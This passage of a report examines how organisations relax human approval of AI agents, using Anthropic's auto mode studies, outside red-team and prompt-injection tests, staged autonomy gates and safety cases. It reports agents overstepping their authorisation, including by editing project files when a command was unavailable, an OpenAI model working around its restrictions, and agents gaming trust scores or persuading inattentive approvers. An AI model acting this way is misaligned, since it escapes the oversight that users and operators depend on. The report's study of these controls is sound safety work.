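Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change. By then users were approving 97% of requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject when the agent submits them for approval. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

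Users had also weakened human approval themselves, so for many sessions the realistic alternative to the classifier was no check at all. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

Anthropic's main experiment measured the catch rate directly. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved. The classifier then judged the same commands. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

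| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If both had reviewed every command and either could have stopped it, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed, compared with the 16 or so expected from their overall catch rate. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

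The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's catch rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but fatigue within the session can't explain why the testers' rate was so low near the start. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared what happened in a test environment. Showing people fewer requests would probably help, but the low early rate suggests that it would not be enough.

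Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

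In an update dated October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before their organisations switched. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default for Claude Code on every plan from version 2.1.283. The published safety figures are all for Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for apps where the agent does other kinds of work.

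### How strong the August evidence is

Anthropic designed the product, commissioned or ran the studies and published the results. It also benefits if customers let agents work for longer. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the announcement omits several details readers would need to check them.

One of these is the number of different commands in the tester study. If the 1,053 testers saw only 20 different commands between them, the classifier's 89% would be based on only about 20 cases, because the classifier would probably judge the same command similarly each time. Another is the classifier's false-alarm rate in that study, which matters because software that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

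The testers also differ from ordinary users because they worked on code that was not theirs and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. An engineer whose own database is at risk would probably read more carefully, although the testers knew that someone was evaluating them. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate for the retailer's employee, who handles real money and knows the returns policy. It does show that a review step can be nearly useless even when everyone involved believes it is working.

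The comparison of real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. Those who chose auto mode may have had safer tasks or more experience. Assigning the mode at random, as in the retailer's refund trial, would have removed this difference.

The way sessions were flagged could also produce the gap alone. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would be harmful. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions make a session more likely to be flagged, only 2.4% would be harmful. These percentages match Anthropic's, yet the two modes would be equally dangerous. Anthropic has not published the number of sessions or the share flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

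The grading adds more uncertainty, because a developer may knowingly approve a risky deletion without having typed a request for it. If the model counted that as harm the user had not asked for, manual approval would look worse than it was.

The announcement gives no new miss rate for real overreaching actions, the classifier's weak point in March. The March figure of 17% may be out of date, because Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The 89% figure can't replace it, because it comes from planted commands that were clearly dangerous, whereas most of the classifier's mistakes in March were about whether the user had agreed to an action.

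The benefit is uncertain too. At business customers that adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes for review. But teams that adopt new tools early may be more productive anyway, and more changes do not necessarily mean more useful work.

### Tests by outsiders

Two outside companies tested auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research ran synthetic attacks against the classifier, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept one set of attacks secret, and on that set the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed. This is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use.

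The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile text in material the agent reads could make it harm the user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with all permission checks off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to stop. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the models than about the change in approval. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI systems, responded that he would like more independent confirmation.

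Academic tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could act on, such as a request to cancel "stale" jobs when some belonged to other people. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81%).

Part of the reason was auto mode's second tier, which allows edits inside the project without checking them. The test projects contained files that controlled running jobs and stored data, and when the usual command was unavailable, the agent often edited these files instead. Auto mode allowed all 51 of the harmful edits. The classifier also missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it examined, or 70%, and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

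Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% are not comparable. They deliberately chose hard cases, while Anthropic measured overreach in ordinary work. Most real projects also don't let an agent cancel a colleague's job by editing a text file. Still, the results show that a classifier's miss rate depends heavily on how clearly users state what they want. They also show the danger of attaching a control to a tool. If the retailer checks every use of the refund tool but lets the agent edit order records freely, the agent could mark an item as unpaid and trigger a refund that nobody checks.

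A test from October suggests that human and automated approvers share a limit. The same command can have different effects in different projects, because it may run other code stored there. A command to tidy up a project might delete temporary files in one and the only copy of the source code in another. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command damaged a file in this way. Harm occurred in 62.7% of them with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval, a difference that could be due to chance. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%.

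Their own system runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, then shows the approver what changed. When they used it in Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, harm fell to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden damage and 10.0% on the broader set. They were testing a competitor to their own system. They also ran auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier, so the figures do not measure the product Anthropic sells. The comparison between the two methods of approval is more reliable, since both used the same agent and approver model.

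In a further experiment on the tasks with hidden damage, an approver model that saw the conversation but not the effects blocked 61.8% of harmless commands. When given a report of the effects, it blocked 1.0% of them, and harm also fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The retailer can apply this to its own approval screen. A request reading "Refund $80?" gives the employee little information to judge by. The screen could instead show the price paid, the delivery date, any earlier refunds on the order and the customer's photograph of the lamp.

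### Where Anthropic still advises human review

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although the testers in the August study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The recommendation makes sense if people read a few important requests far more carefully than the testers read a long series of routine ones. That is plausible, but the study did not test it.

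The equivalent for the retailer would be to let a classifier check refunds while the employee keeps approving deletions. At one minute each, the employee's 300 daily approvals take five hours. If the employee spent those five hours on the 50 deletions alone, each would get six minutes, enough to check recent logins or contact the customer. The retailer would save no wages, and it would still have to plant some wrong deletions to find out whether the employee used the extra time to check.

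## Relaxing controls in stages

The retailer can remove the approval step for refunds gradually. Before each change, it can weigh the losses it would risk against the cost of keeping the control, which is the comparison in the sixth premise.

### Four stages

A stage is a defined level of independence for one action class, with its own controls. The retailer could take refunds through four of them:

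| Stage | What happens to a refund | What the retailer can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | The agent proposes, but staff decide and pay on their own | How often proposals are wrong, at no risk to customers | Whether the payment tool works, or how customers respond to the agent |
| 2. Approval of each action | An employee approves, corrects or refuses each proposal | How often proposals are wrong in the agent's own conversations | How the agent and customers behave when nobody checks first |
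| 3. Action within caps, with sampled review | The agent pays at once, and an employee later reviews a random share | The error rate without approval | Much about rare failures, or about refunds above the caps |
| 4. Monitoring alone | The agent pays at once, and an employee sees only the monitor's alarms | Trends across a large number of refunds | Failures that leave no sign the monitor can detect |

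In shadow mode, staff should decide each refund before they see the agent's proposal, so that it can't influence them. Staff make mistakes too, so when the two decisions differ, a second employee can judge both without knowing which is the agent's. The retailer would have 300 proposals within two days, enough to reject a poor agent before it costs any money. But staff still talk to the customers, so the agent works from answers to questions the staff asked and may do worse when it has to ask its own.

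*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs all the work, a collaborator shares it, and a consultant advises an agent that takes the lead. An approver steps in only to resolve problems or sign off important actions, and an observer can only watch and switch the agent off. The retailer's employee is an approver in stage 2 and close to an observer in stage 4. Shadow mode matches none of the levels, because nothing the agent proposes takes effect. The scale is also too coarse for the retailer's plan, because an employee who approves every refund and one who approves only those above $90 are both approvers.

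The retailer can treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still be required to ask before every action, so a better model is not in itself a reason to move to the next stage. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the same five levels and calls for more rigorous governance controls at the higher ones. The retailer should therefore have caps, monitoring and a way to undo mistakes in place before it gives up approval.

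Feng and colleagues also suggest a way to measure how much help an agent needs. Testers run the agent on a benchmark with no help, then add help until it reaches a target success rate. That order suits practice tasks, where a failure does no harm, but with real customers the retailer has to start with the most help and gradually reduce it.

### Rules for moving up and down

A gate is the set of conditions that an action class must meet before it moves to the next stage. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes one for an agent that learns from a professional's corrections. The system tracks each skill separately, much as the retailer tracks each action class. A skill starts with observation only, then moves to isolated drafts, to drafts that a person must endorse, and finally to autonomous work under monitoring.

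After the observation period, for which a person's authorisation is enough, a skill moves up if and only if

ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago), and ρ(now) ≤ τ, and *s* ≥ *p*, and *H* = 1.

Here ρ is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window of consecutive cases that a person had to correct. It must have fallen and be no higher than a threshold τ. The share of outputs with an acceptable quality score, *s*, must be at least *p*, but only if the organisation has a validated way to score quality. *H* is 1 if the system has recorded a person's authorisation. The system demotes a skill automatically, without a person's authorisation, if the correction rate rises above a second threshold or the cases become too unlike those the agent has handled before.

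The requirement that the correction rate must fall excludes an agent that never needs correcting, because its rate can't drop below zero. An agent with a steady average of one correction per window would meet the requirement only about a third of the time, by chance. The retailer could drop this requirement and rely on the threshold.

A more serious weakness, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Suppose that 4% of the refund agent's proposals are wrong in every window. If the employee catches 80% of these errors in the first window and 20% three windows later, the correction rate falls from 3.2% to 0.8%. The rate has fallen and is now low, so growing inattention alone could meet both conditions.

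They recommend planting mistakes to monitor the reviewer's attention, but the formula does not include the result. The retailer could include it by dividing the correction rate by the share of planted mistakes that the employee catches. In this example, 0.8% divided by 0.2 gives the true rate of 4%. Demotion has a similar problem because people intervene only in exceptional cases once a skill is autonomous, so corrections may stay rare even if the work gets worse.

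The paper's pilot did not test promotion or demotion. It used 40 to 60 prompts for each comparison and one collection of professional material, and a language model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Organising the material into a guide to the professional's methods raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the topic changed, the score fell to 0.930, and switching to another way of generating answers restored it to 0.957. Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and they present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism.

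Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, has published a design with a similar aim. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. The score determines the agent's tier:

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
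|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list data |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write data, with human approval of high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit only afterwards |

An agent must keep its score at least five points above the next tier's minimum for the whole window to move up. It moves down as soon as its score falls below its current tier's minimum. The five-point buffer stops it from switching back and forth between tiers. A separate minimum for safety prevents good results in other areas from hiding a dangerous one.

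Fifty actions are far too few for this purpose. By the rule of three, 50 actions without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 17. The retailer's agent would complete 50 requests in just over an hour, and only two or three would be deletions. Because the score covers all of the agent's work, the agent could be given permission to delete accounts based mostly on how it answers questions. If accuracy is the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent that gets 15% of tasks wrong but has full marks on every other measure scores just over 96, enough for the autonomous tier. The post is a vendor's proposal for using its own products, and it gives no results.

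Even so, some of the engineering is worth copying. The software that enforces the tiers runs outside the agent, so an agent can't ignore a demotion. AWS also plants test cases in live traffic and lowers the maximum safety score when operators reject proposals. If they reject 30% of proposals, the score can't exceed 70.

Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, adds that trust should decay when an agent is inactive. This draft is an individual's proposal to the body that sets internet standards, not a standard. It requires a person to approve every increase in authority but allows automatic reductions. All three designs make demotion faster than promotion. This makes sense for refunds because wrongly restoring approval costs the retailer $125 a day in wages, while wrongly removing it could cost thousands if someone finds a way to exploit the agent.

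### A plan for the refund agent

The retailer writes down its plan before it collects any of the evidence:

| Stage | Main controls | Gate to the next stage | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow mode | Staff decide and pay every refund | 300 proposals, none bad | 2 days |
| 2. Approval | An employee approves every refund | 3,000 proposals, none bad; the employee catches at least 40 of 50 planted mistakes | 25 days |
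| 3. Caps and sampled review | The agent pays up to $100 a refund, two refunds per customer in 90 days and 300 refunds a day; an employee reviews a random 10% | 3,000 reviewed refunds, none bad; the monitor catches at least 45 of 50 planted mistakes | 120 days |
| 4. Monitoring alone | The same caps; a model judge reads every trace | None | No limit |

The finance director must also sign each promotion. A refund counts as bad if the retailer should not have paid it or if the amount was materially too high. Minor errors, such as a forgotten delivery fee, have a separate limit. Proposals that the employee rightly refused or corrected also count as bad.

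Stage 2 lasts 25 days because the 50 planted mistakes arrive at two a day, although the agent needs only 12 days to make 3,000 proposals.

An agent that gets 1 proposal in 100 wrong has almost no chance of passing the gate. It should stay under approval, because at that error rate a careful employee can save more than the approvals cost. But even an agent that gets 1 in 10,000 wrong has a 26% chance of making a mistake in 3,000 proposals. The retailer could let an agent with one bad proposal continue to 4,700 proposals and pass if it makes no more mistakes. An agent whose true error rate is 1 in 1,000 would then have about an 8% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

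After 3,000 refunds with no detected errors, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1%, or 0.25 bad refunds a day. At $100 each, bad refunds would lose the retailer at most $25 a day, while approvals cost $125 a day. If the retailer detects only 78% of failures, the maximum loss rises to about $32 a day. Losses would match the cost of approvals only if 1 refund in 200 were bad, so there is some margin for the extra fraud that may follow when approval ends. On these figures, the sixth premise holds for refunds.

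In stage 3, review drops to 10% of refunds, or 25 a day, so reviewing the next 3,000 takes 120 days. The agent pays 30,000 refunds in that time. If 1 in 1,000 is bad, the retailer loses up to $3,000 on 30 bad refunds, and the reviewer sees only about three of them.

The retailer also saves no wages during this stage if it reviews refunds properly, because 25 ten-minute reviews take as long as 250 one-minute approvals. But customers get their money sooner, and the retailer gets evidence about refunds that nobody approved first. It could review all 250 refunds a day and finish in 12 days for the same total of $15,000, but that would take five or six people a day and cover much less of the year.

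The randomised trial of refunds without approval would be a good way to begin stage 3. It also produces 25 reviewed cases a day, but only those 25 refunds go out without approval. To learn how dishonest customers respond, the retailer would still need a period with approval removed for everyone. The daily cap of 300 is only about 50 above the average, which limits the damage from a sudden wave of fraud. The retailer would have to raise the cap before Christmas, or the employee would face a long queue of genuine requests.

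The savings come in stage 4. If 1 refund in 1,000 is bad, a judge set to the higher of the two alarm thresholds raises about two alarms a day, which cost about $10 to review. Bad refunds add at most $25 a day, bringing the total to at most about $35, so the retailer saves about $90 a day, or $33,000 a year. The retailer would be wise to spend $25 of the daily savings on five random reviews, to look for failures that the planted mistakes don't cover.

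Deletions still need approval. Approving 50 a day, at one minute each, costs $25 in wages. Even after 60 clean days, the evidence would be compatible with one wrong deletion every 20 days, so removing approval might save the retailer only $500 for each customer whose account was wrongly erased. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorises it, so approval does not make a deletion any less permanent. Before relaxing this control, the retailer should make deletions reversible, for example with the seven-day delay, and then collect a new record.

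### Demotion and rollback

The retailer also decides in advance what will send refunds back to an earlier stage:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One leak of customer data, or one payment above a cap | Suspend the agent |
| Two bad refunds among the last 250 reviewed | Return to approval |
| A payment without a trace, or a gap in the logs | Return to approval until someone explains it |
| A new model, tool or permission | Return to approval until the agent passes the required tests |

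With 25 reviews a day, the last 250 cover ten days. If the true rate of bad refunds is 1 in 1,000, reviewers would find two or more by chance in about 3% of ten-day periods. If the rate rises to 1 in 50, they would find two or more in 96%. The CUSUM alarm for minor errors is slower in stage 3 because collecting 100 reviews now takes four days. Detecting a doubling of the error rate would take about 24 days instead of six, so the retailer would also take longer to notice that it should restore the control it relaxed.

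Automatic demotion works only if somebody can do the approvals again. The approvals take more than four hours a day, and an employee who has moved to another job may not have that time. The retailer has to keep someone trained and available, especially at Christmas, when a demotion would produce the longest queue.

The retailer should practise rollback before stage 3 and repeat the exercise every few months:

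1. A manager restores the approval step without warning, and an engineer measures how long it takes before the payment system rejects an unapproved test refund.
2. The engineer checks what happened to refunds that were in progress at that moment.
3. The team reinstalls the previous version of the agent and runs the reference set on it.
4. Someone deletes a test account, restores it from a backup and logs in.

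The agent pays about ten refunds an hour, so every hour of delay puts about $1,000 at risk. AWS says its emergency stop usually takes effect within seconds, but the retailer needs to time its own. During the exercise, the retailer may also find that the provider has withdrawn the old model, in which case it can only return the work to its staff. Reinstalling old software doesn't recover money the agent has already paid.

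### Twin-engine airliners

Aviation has a well-documented precedent for relaxing a safety limit in stages. If a twin-engine airliner loses one engine, it has to reach an airport on the other. According to *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), published by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, American rules in 1953 required airliners with two or three engines to stay within 60 minutes of an airport, and from 1964 the limit applied only to those with two. ETOPS is the FAA's name for flights beyond the limit.

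The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the limit grew. The agency allowed 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. Each approval had two parts, one for the combination of airplane and engine and one for the airline. The main measure was the rate at which engines shut down in flight, averaged over 12 months. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* sets these limits for combinations with a service record, and the airline requirements come from the earlier guidance:

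| Maximum time from an airport | In-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Airline's experience |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 or fewer, with corrections expected to bring the rate down to 0.02 | 12 months with the same airplane and engine |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 or fewer | 12 months of 120-minute operation |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 or fewer | For 207 minutes, an existing 180-minute approval |

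The airframe-engine combination normally also needed 250,000 engine-hours of service worldwide. At the limit for 180-minute approval, one shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours, the FAA would expect five shutdowns over that service. This allowed it to measure the shutdown rate, which it could not have done for crashes.

A shutdown is a near miss, because the other engine usually keeps the airplane flying. If engines failed independently at that limit, a twin-engine airliner would lose both within three hours of each other only about once in 400 million flight hours. But some causes affect both engines. In 1983, a twin-engine airliner had to land without power because it had taken on too little fuel, and in 2001 another had to because of a fuel leak. The FAA now requires a low-fuel alert as well as reliable engines. A misread returns policy could likewise affect hundreds of the retailer's refunds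 at once.

Extended twin-engine flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, while the engine shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level. The FAA credits its design and maintenance requirements with much of this improvement. Applicants also had to show in flight tests that a crew could safely divert to an airport with one engine out, which is comparable to testing a rollback in software.

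Demotion was less automatic than in the retailer's plan. If an airline flew ten twin-engine airplanes for ten hours a day each, one engine shutdown would put its rate at 0.014 for a year, above the strictest limit. The FAA therefore does not withdraw an approval because of the rate alone. It requires the airline to investigate, and may shorten the permitted distance or revoke the approval if it finds a systemic problem. A wrong demotion could close an airline's routes but would only add some unnecessary approvals at the retailer, so the retailer can demote first and investigate afterwards.

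The comparison with an AI agent fails in several ways. An approved engine changes slowly, and the FAA tells airlines to consider how any change to equipment or procedures might affect the original evaluation. A model provider can replace the model behind thousands of agents in a day. If the retailer's system changes every 30 days and the retailer restarts the count each time, stage 3 yields only 750 reviewed refunds per version, which support a bound of 1 in 250. Relaxing a control on refunds can also attract fraudsters, a risk that doesn't arise with engines. Finally, a bad refund can look exactly like a good one, so it is easier to miss than a stopped engine, which a crew always notices.

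Airlines could pool records of identical engines worldwide, but two retailers using the same model will usually have different tools and policies. Aviation also found a way to rely less on long records: beginning with the Boeing 777, manufacturers could get approval without service experience if they showed that they had removed the known causes of failure in earlier designs and passed much more demanding tests. The retailer could similarly test a new version on every bad refund on record before releasing it to customers. Passing these tests would justify shortening a stage but not skipping it, since new failures may not resemble old ones.

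### Pressure, gaming and more capable models

People who want the agent to succeed may promote it too early. The accounts show the wages for approvals every month, but not undetected bad refunds. It helps to set the gates in advance and to give the final decision to the finance director, who answers for the losses. If nobody acts, the agent stays at its current stage. The FAA also faced years of pressure from airlines, and it allowed longer flights only with lower shutdown rates. But the FAA is a regulator and doesn't earn money from flights, whereas the retailer judges its own agent and can lower its own thresholds.

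A gate also gives people a reason to improve the number without improving the work. When the FAA proposed its 2007 rule, many comments were attempts to reduce the number of events that counted as shutdowns, or to soften the consequences of a high rate. The retailer's staff could record a bad refund as a goodwill payment, or keep difficult customers away from the agent until it passes the gate. Written definitions and an outside reviewer make this harder.

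A measure can also reward the wrong behaviour. Sato's trust score includes the share of refusals after which the agent retries successfully. The software checks each retry against policy, but if the policy has a gap, an agent that finds a way around a refusal would earn a better score. Feng and colleagues suggest that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive approver to accept riskier actions. Planted mistakes would at least show the retailer whether its approver had become inattentive.

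Some people argue that controls should tighten as models improve, because a more capable agent can do more damage and find more gaps in its restrictions. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this view. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff limited access to a model that could work alone for long periods. The model was more persistent than earlier ones and sometimes worked around its restrictions in ways that the existing tests had not covered. Each step it took could look acceptable, while the steps together led to something the user would not have approved.

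OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. The company then replayed a small set of cases where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

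This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no detection rates. OpenAI also already knew about the problems in the replayed cases when it designed the safeguards, so these cases are weak evidence about new kinds of failure. Still, because access was limited, OpenAI found the problem before more people used the model and could reverse its decision.

The argument for tighter controls applies more strongly to the retailer the more its agent can access. If the agent can only move money through a tool that pays at most $100 on a genuine order, a more capable model can't pay more than that unless it finds a way around the tool. But if the agent can run any command on the retailer's servers, each improvement in the model may increase the number of harmful things it can do. The retailer could relax approval for small refunds while tightening the agent's other permissions, and restore the approval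 requirement whenever it installs a new model.

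## Making the case to auditors and regulators

The retailer's finance director can question the engineers before approving the move to sampled review. Outside accountants, insurers and regulators did not gather the evidence and may doubt the people who did, so they need the reasoning in writing, including its weak points.

### A short assurance case for refunds

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. People usually call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. The case starts with a claim precise enough that evidence could show it to be false, and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence that a reader can check. It also lists defeaters, which are doubts that would undermine the claim if they were correct.

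The retailer's case for letting the agent pay refunds before anyone checks them might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | With caps and a random 10% review, bad refunds will cost less than $125 a day on average, which is what approvals cost in wages |
| The record is complete | Every payment in the ledger matches one log entry, and the accountant holds the log's nightly hashes |
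| Bad proposals are rare | The employee found none in 3,000 proposals, and caught 40 of 50 planted mistakes |
| The system is the same | The configuration hash and the results on the reference set have not changed |
| Losses are limited | The agent can pay at most $100 a refund, two refunds per customer in 90 days and 300 refunds a day |

If the employee notices every bad proposal, the record supports an upper bound of $25 a day. But a score of 40 out of 50 means the true catch rate could be as low as 66%. That would raise the bound to $25/0.66, or about $38 a day, which still leaves a wide margin.

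The first doubt is that the planted mistakes were easier to spot than real ones. The claim holds as long as the employee catches more than one bad proposal in five, since $25/0.2 is $125. But the paid testers in Anthropic's August study caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate the bound would be $184 a day. The retailer could answer by asking a fraud specialist to re-examine 750 randomly chosen refunds, using warehouse inspections and customers' histories. If the specialist misses very little and finds no bad refunds, that alone supports a bound of 1 in 250, or $100 a day, however careless the employee was.

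The second doubt is that dishonest customers will try more often once nobody checks refunds first. The retailer can't settle this from its record, all of which it collected under approval, so it has to rely on the limits. Suppose 1 refund in 100 becomes fraudulent, at a cost of up to $250 a day. The retailer restores approval if reviewers find two bad refunds among the last 250, and they would have about a 71% chance of finding them in any ten-day period. The main claim could therefore be false for a few weeks, at a cost of a few thousand dollars. The finance director has to accept that risk explicitly, or the retailer should change the claim.

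### When a doubt stays open

The same distinction between evidence about the agent and limits on its actions appears in safety cases for advanced AI models. An inability argument is that a model lacks the skills to cause a certain harm. A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model even if it tried. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a control case that builds on an inability case from Google DeepMind. According to the paper, many of the defeaters it lists (reasons the argument might fail) would be fatal to an inability argument alone, but matter less when the case also relies on control.

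Some of the doubts in that table remain open. One is that an AI system may act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is bad at hiding its actions. The table lists this doubt as high and "Acknowledged, unresolved". Another is that a system may use strategies no human would use, so that comparing it with people understates the risk. The retailer has a version of both problems. Its reviewers may take days to reach a bad refund, and its planted mistakes probably resemble errors that staff make. The daily cap limits the loss from the first problem to $30,000 a day but does not address the second.

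Sources disagree about how much an open defeater, or unresolved doubt, should count against a case. According to the worked case, open defeaters are not in themselves evidence that it will fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that nobody can accept the risk that remains from an unmitigated defeater. Scheming here means a model secretly working against its developers' aims. DeepMind had called its defeaters important but said that its case would hold in the near future, and the reviewers had to assume that the company considered the defeaters acceptable risks.

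The stricter position seems right for a decision to remove a control. A draft can contain open doubts, but before the decision someone should assess each one, tell the people affected by the decision about it, and sign their name to accept it. For the retailer, that means someone signs next to the fraud risk and its dollar figure.

### Updating the case, and the risk of confirmation bias

A case written in May describes the agent as it was at that time. The retailer could keep the case current by linking its claims to live monitoring. If the configuration hash changed, the software would mark "The system is the same" as unsupported, and the main claim would lose its support until the agent passed the required tests. Each clean review would add to the record, and each bad refund would raise the estimated loss. *Defeater Cards* (2026), a format for recording doubts, would help because it includes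 the assumptions behind each doubt, so a change in circumstances can prompt a reassessment.

The objection to such a case is that it invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The people who choose the signals usually want the agent to pass. Software could also record a fall in refusals as an improvement when the employee has merely stopped reading. New data can only update doubts that someone has already listed. After 30,000 refunds the case would look far stronger than at the start, but if the monitor can't detect one kind of fraud, the extra data provide no evidence about it.

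Cases that nobody updates have the same weakness. *Defeater Cards* warns of superficial arguments, "confidence-inflating" defeaters, and confidence figures that give an illusion of rigour. The retailer could lengthen its case without strengthening it by raising the doubt that the agent might pay in the wrong currency, then answering that the payment tool accepts only dollars. The paper proposes recording how severe each doubt is and why the author dismissed it, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

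The review of DeepMind's case recommends that outsiders judge the remaining risk and identify the weakest parts of the case before they see the developer's own assessment. The accountant could read the retailer's evidence and write down an estimate of daily losses before looking at the retailer's own figure of $38. The retailer could also ask its fraud team to write the list of doubts, since that team has the least reason to want the approval step removed.

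These precautions reduce bias but don't test the claim. An update that lowers confidence should therefore take effect automatically, but a person should examine any update that would justify fewer controls before it takes effect.

### Three official approaches

Official rules differ on whether anyone outside the organisation has to see such a case. The EU AI Act is binding law. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording, which covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers located there. The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems.

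Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) takes a lighter approach. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is aimed at organisations that deploy agents. The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including those that contain AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get changes to a device approved in advance.

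| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Singapore's framework | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to show | That the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on logs and oversight | That the organisation has assessed the risks, tested the agent and kept oversight effective | The planned changes, how the maker will test them and what effects they may have |
| To whom | National authorities, and an outside assessment body for some systems | The organisation's own decision-makers | The FDA |
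| When | Before sale or first use, with monitoring afterwards | Before deployment and throughout use | In the marketing submission, before making the changes |
| Can evidence loosen controls? | Oversight must be adequate, with no set procedure for reducing it | Yes, but the framework sets no thresholds | It can remove the need for a new submission, not the need for supervision |

The refund agent probably falls outside the Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as recruitment and credit scoring but not ordinary customer service. An agent that screened the retailer's job applicants would be covered. If the retailer built that agent itself, the retailer would be both its provider and its deployer.

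### Logs and monitoring after sale

The AI Act's high-risk duties, including those in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. For the uses listed in Annex III, they now start on December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, they start on August 2, 2028.

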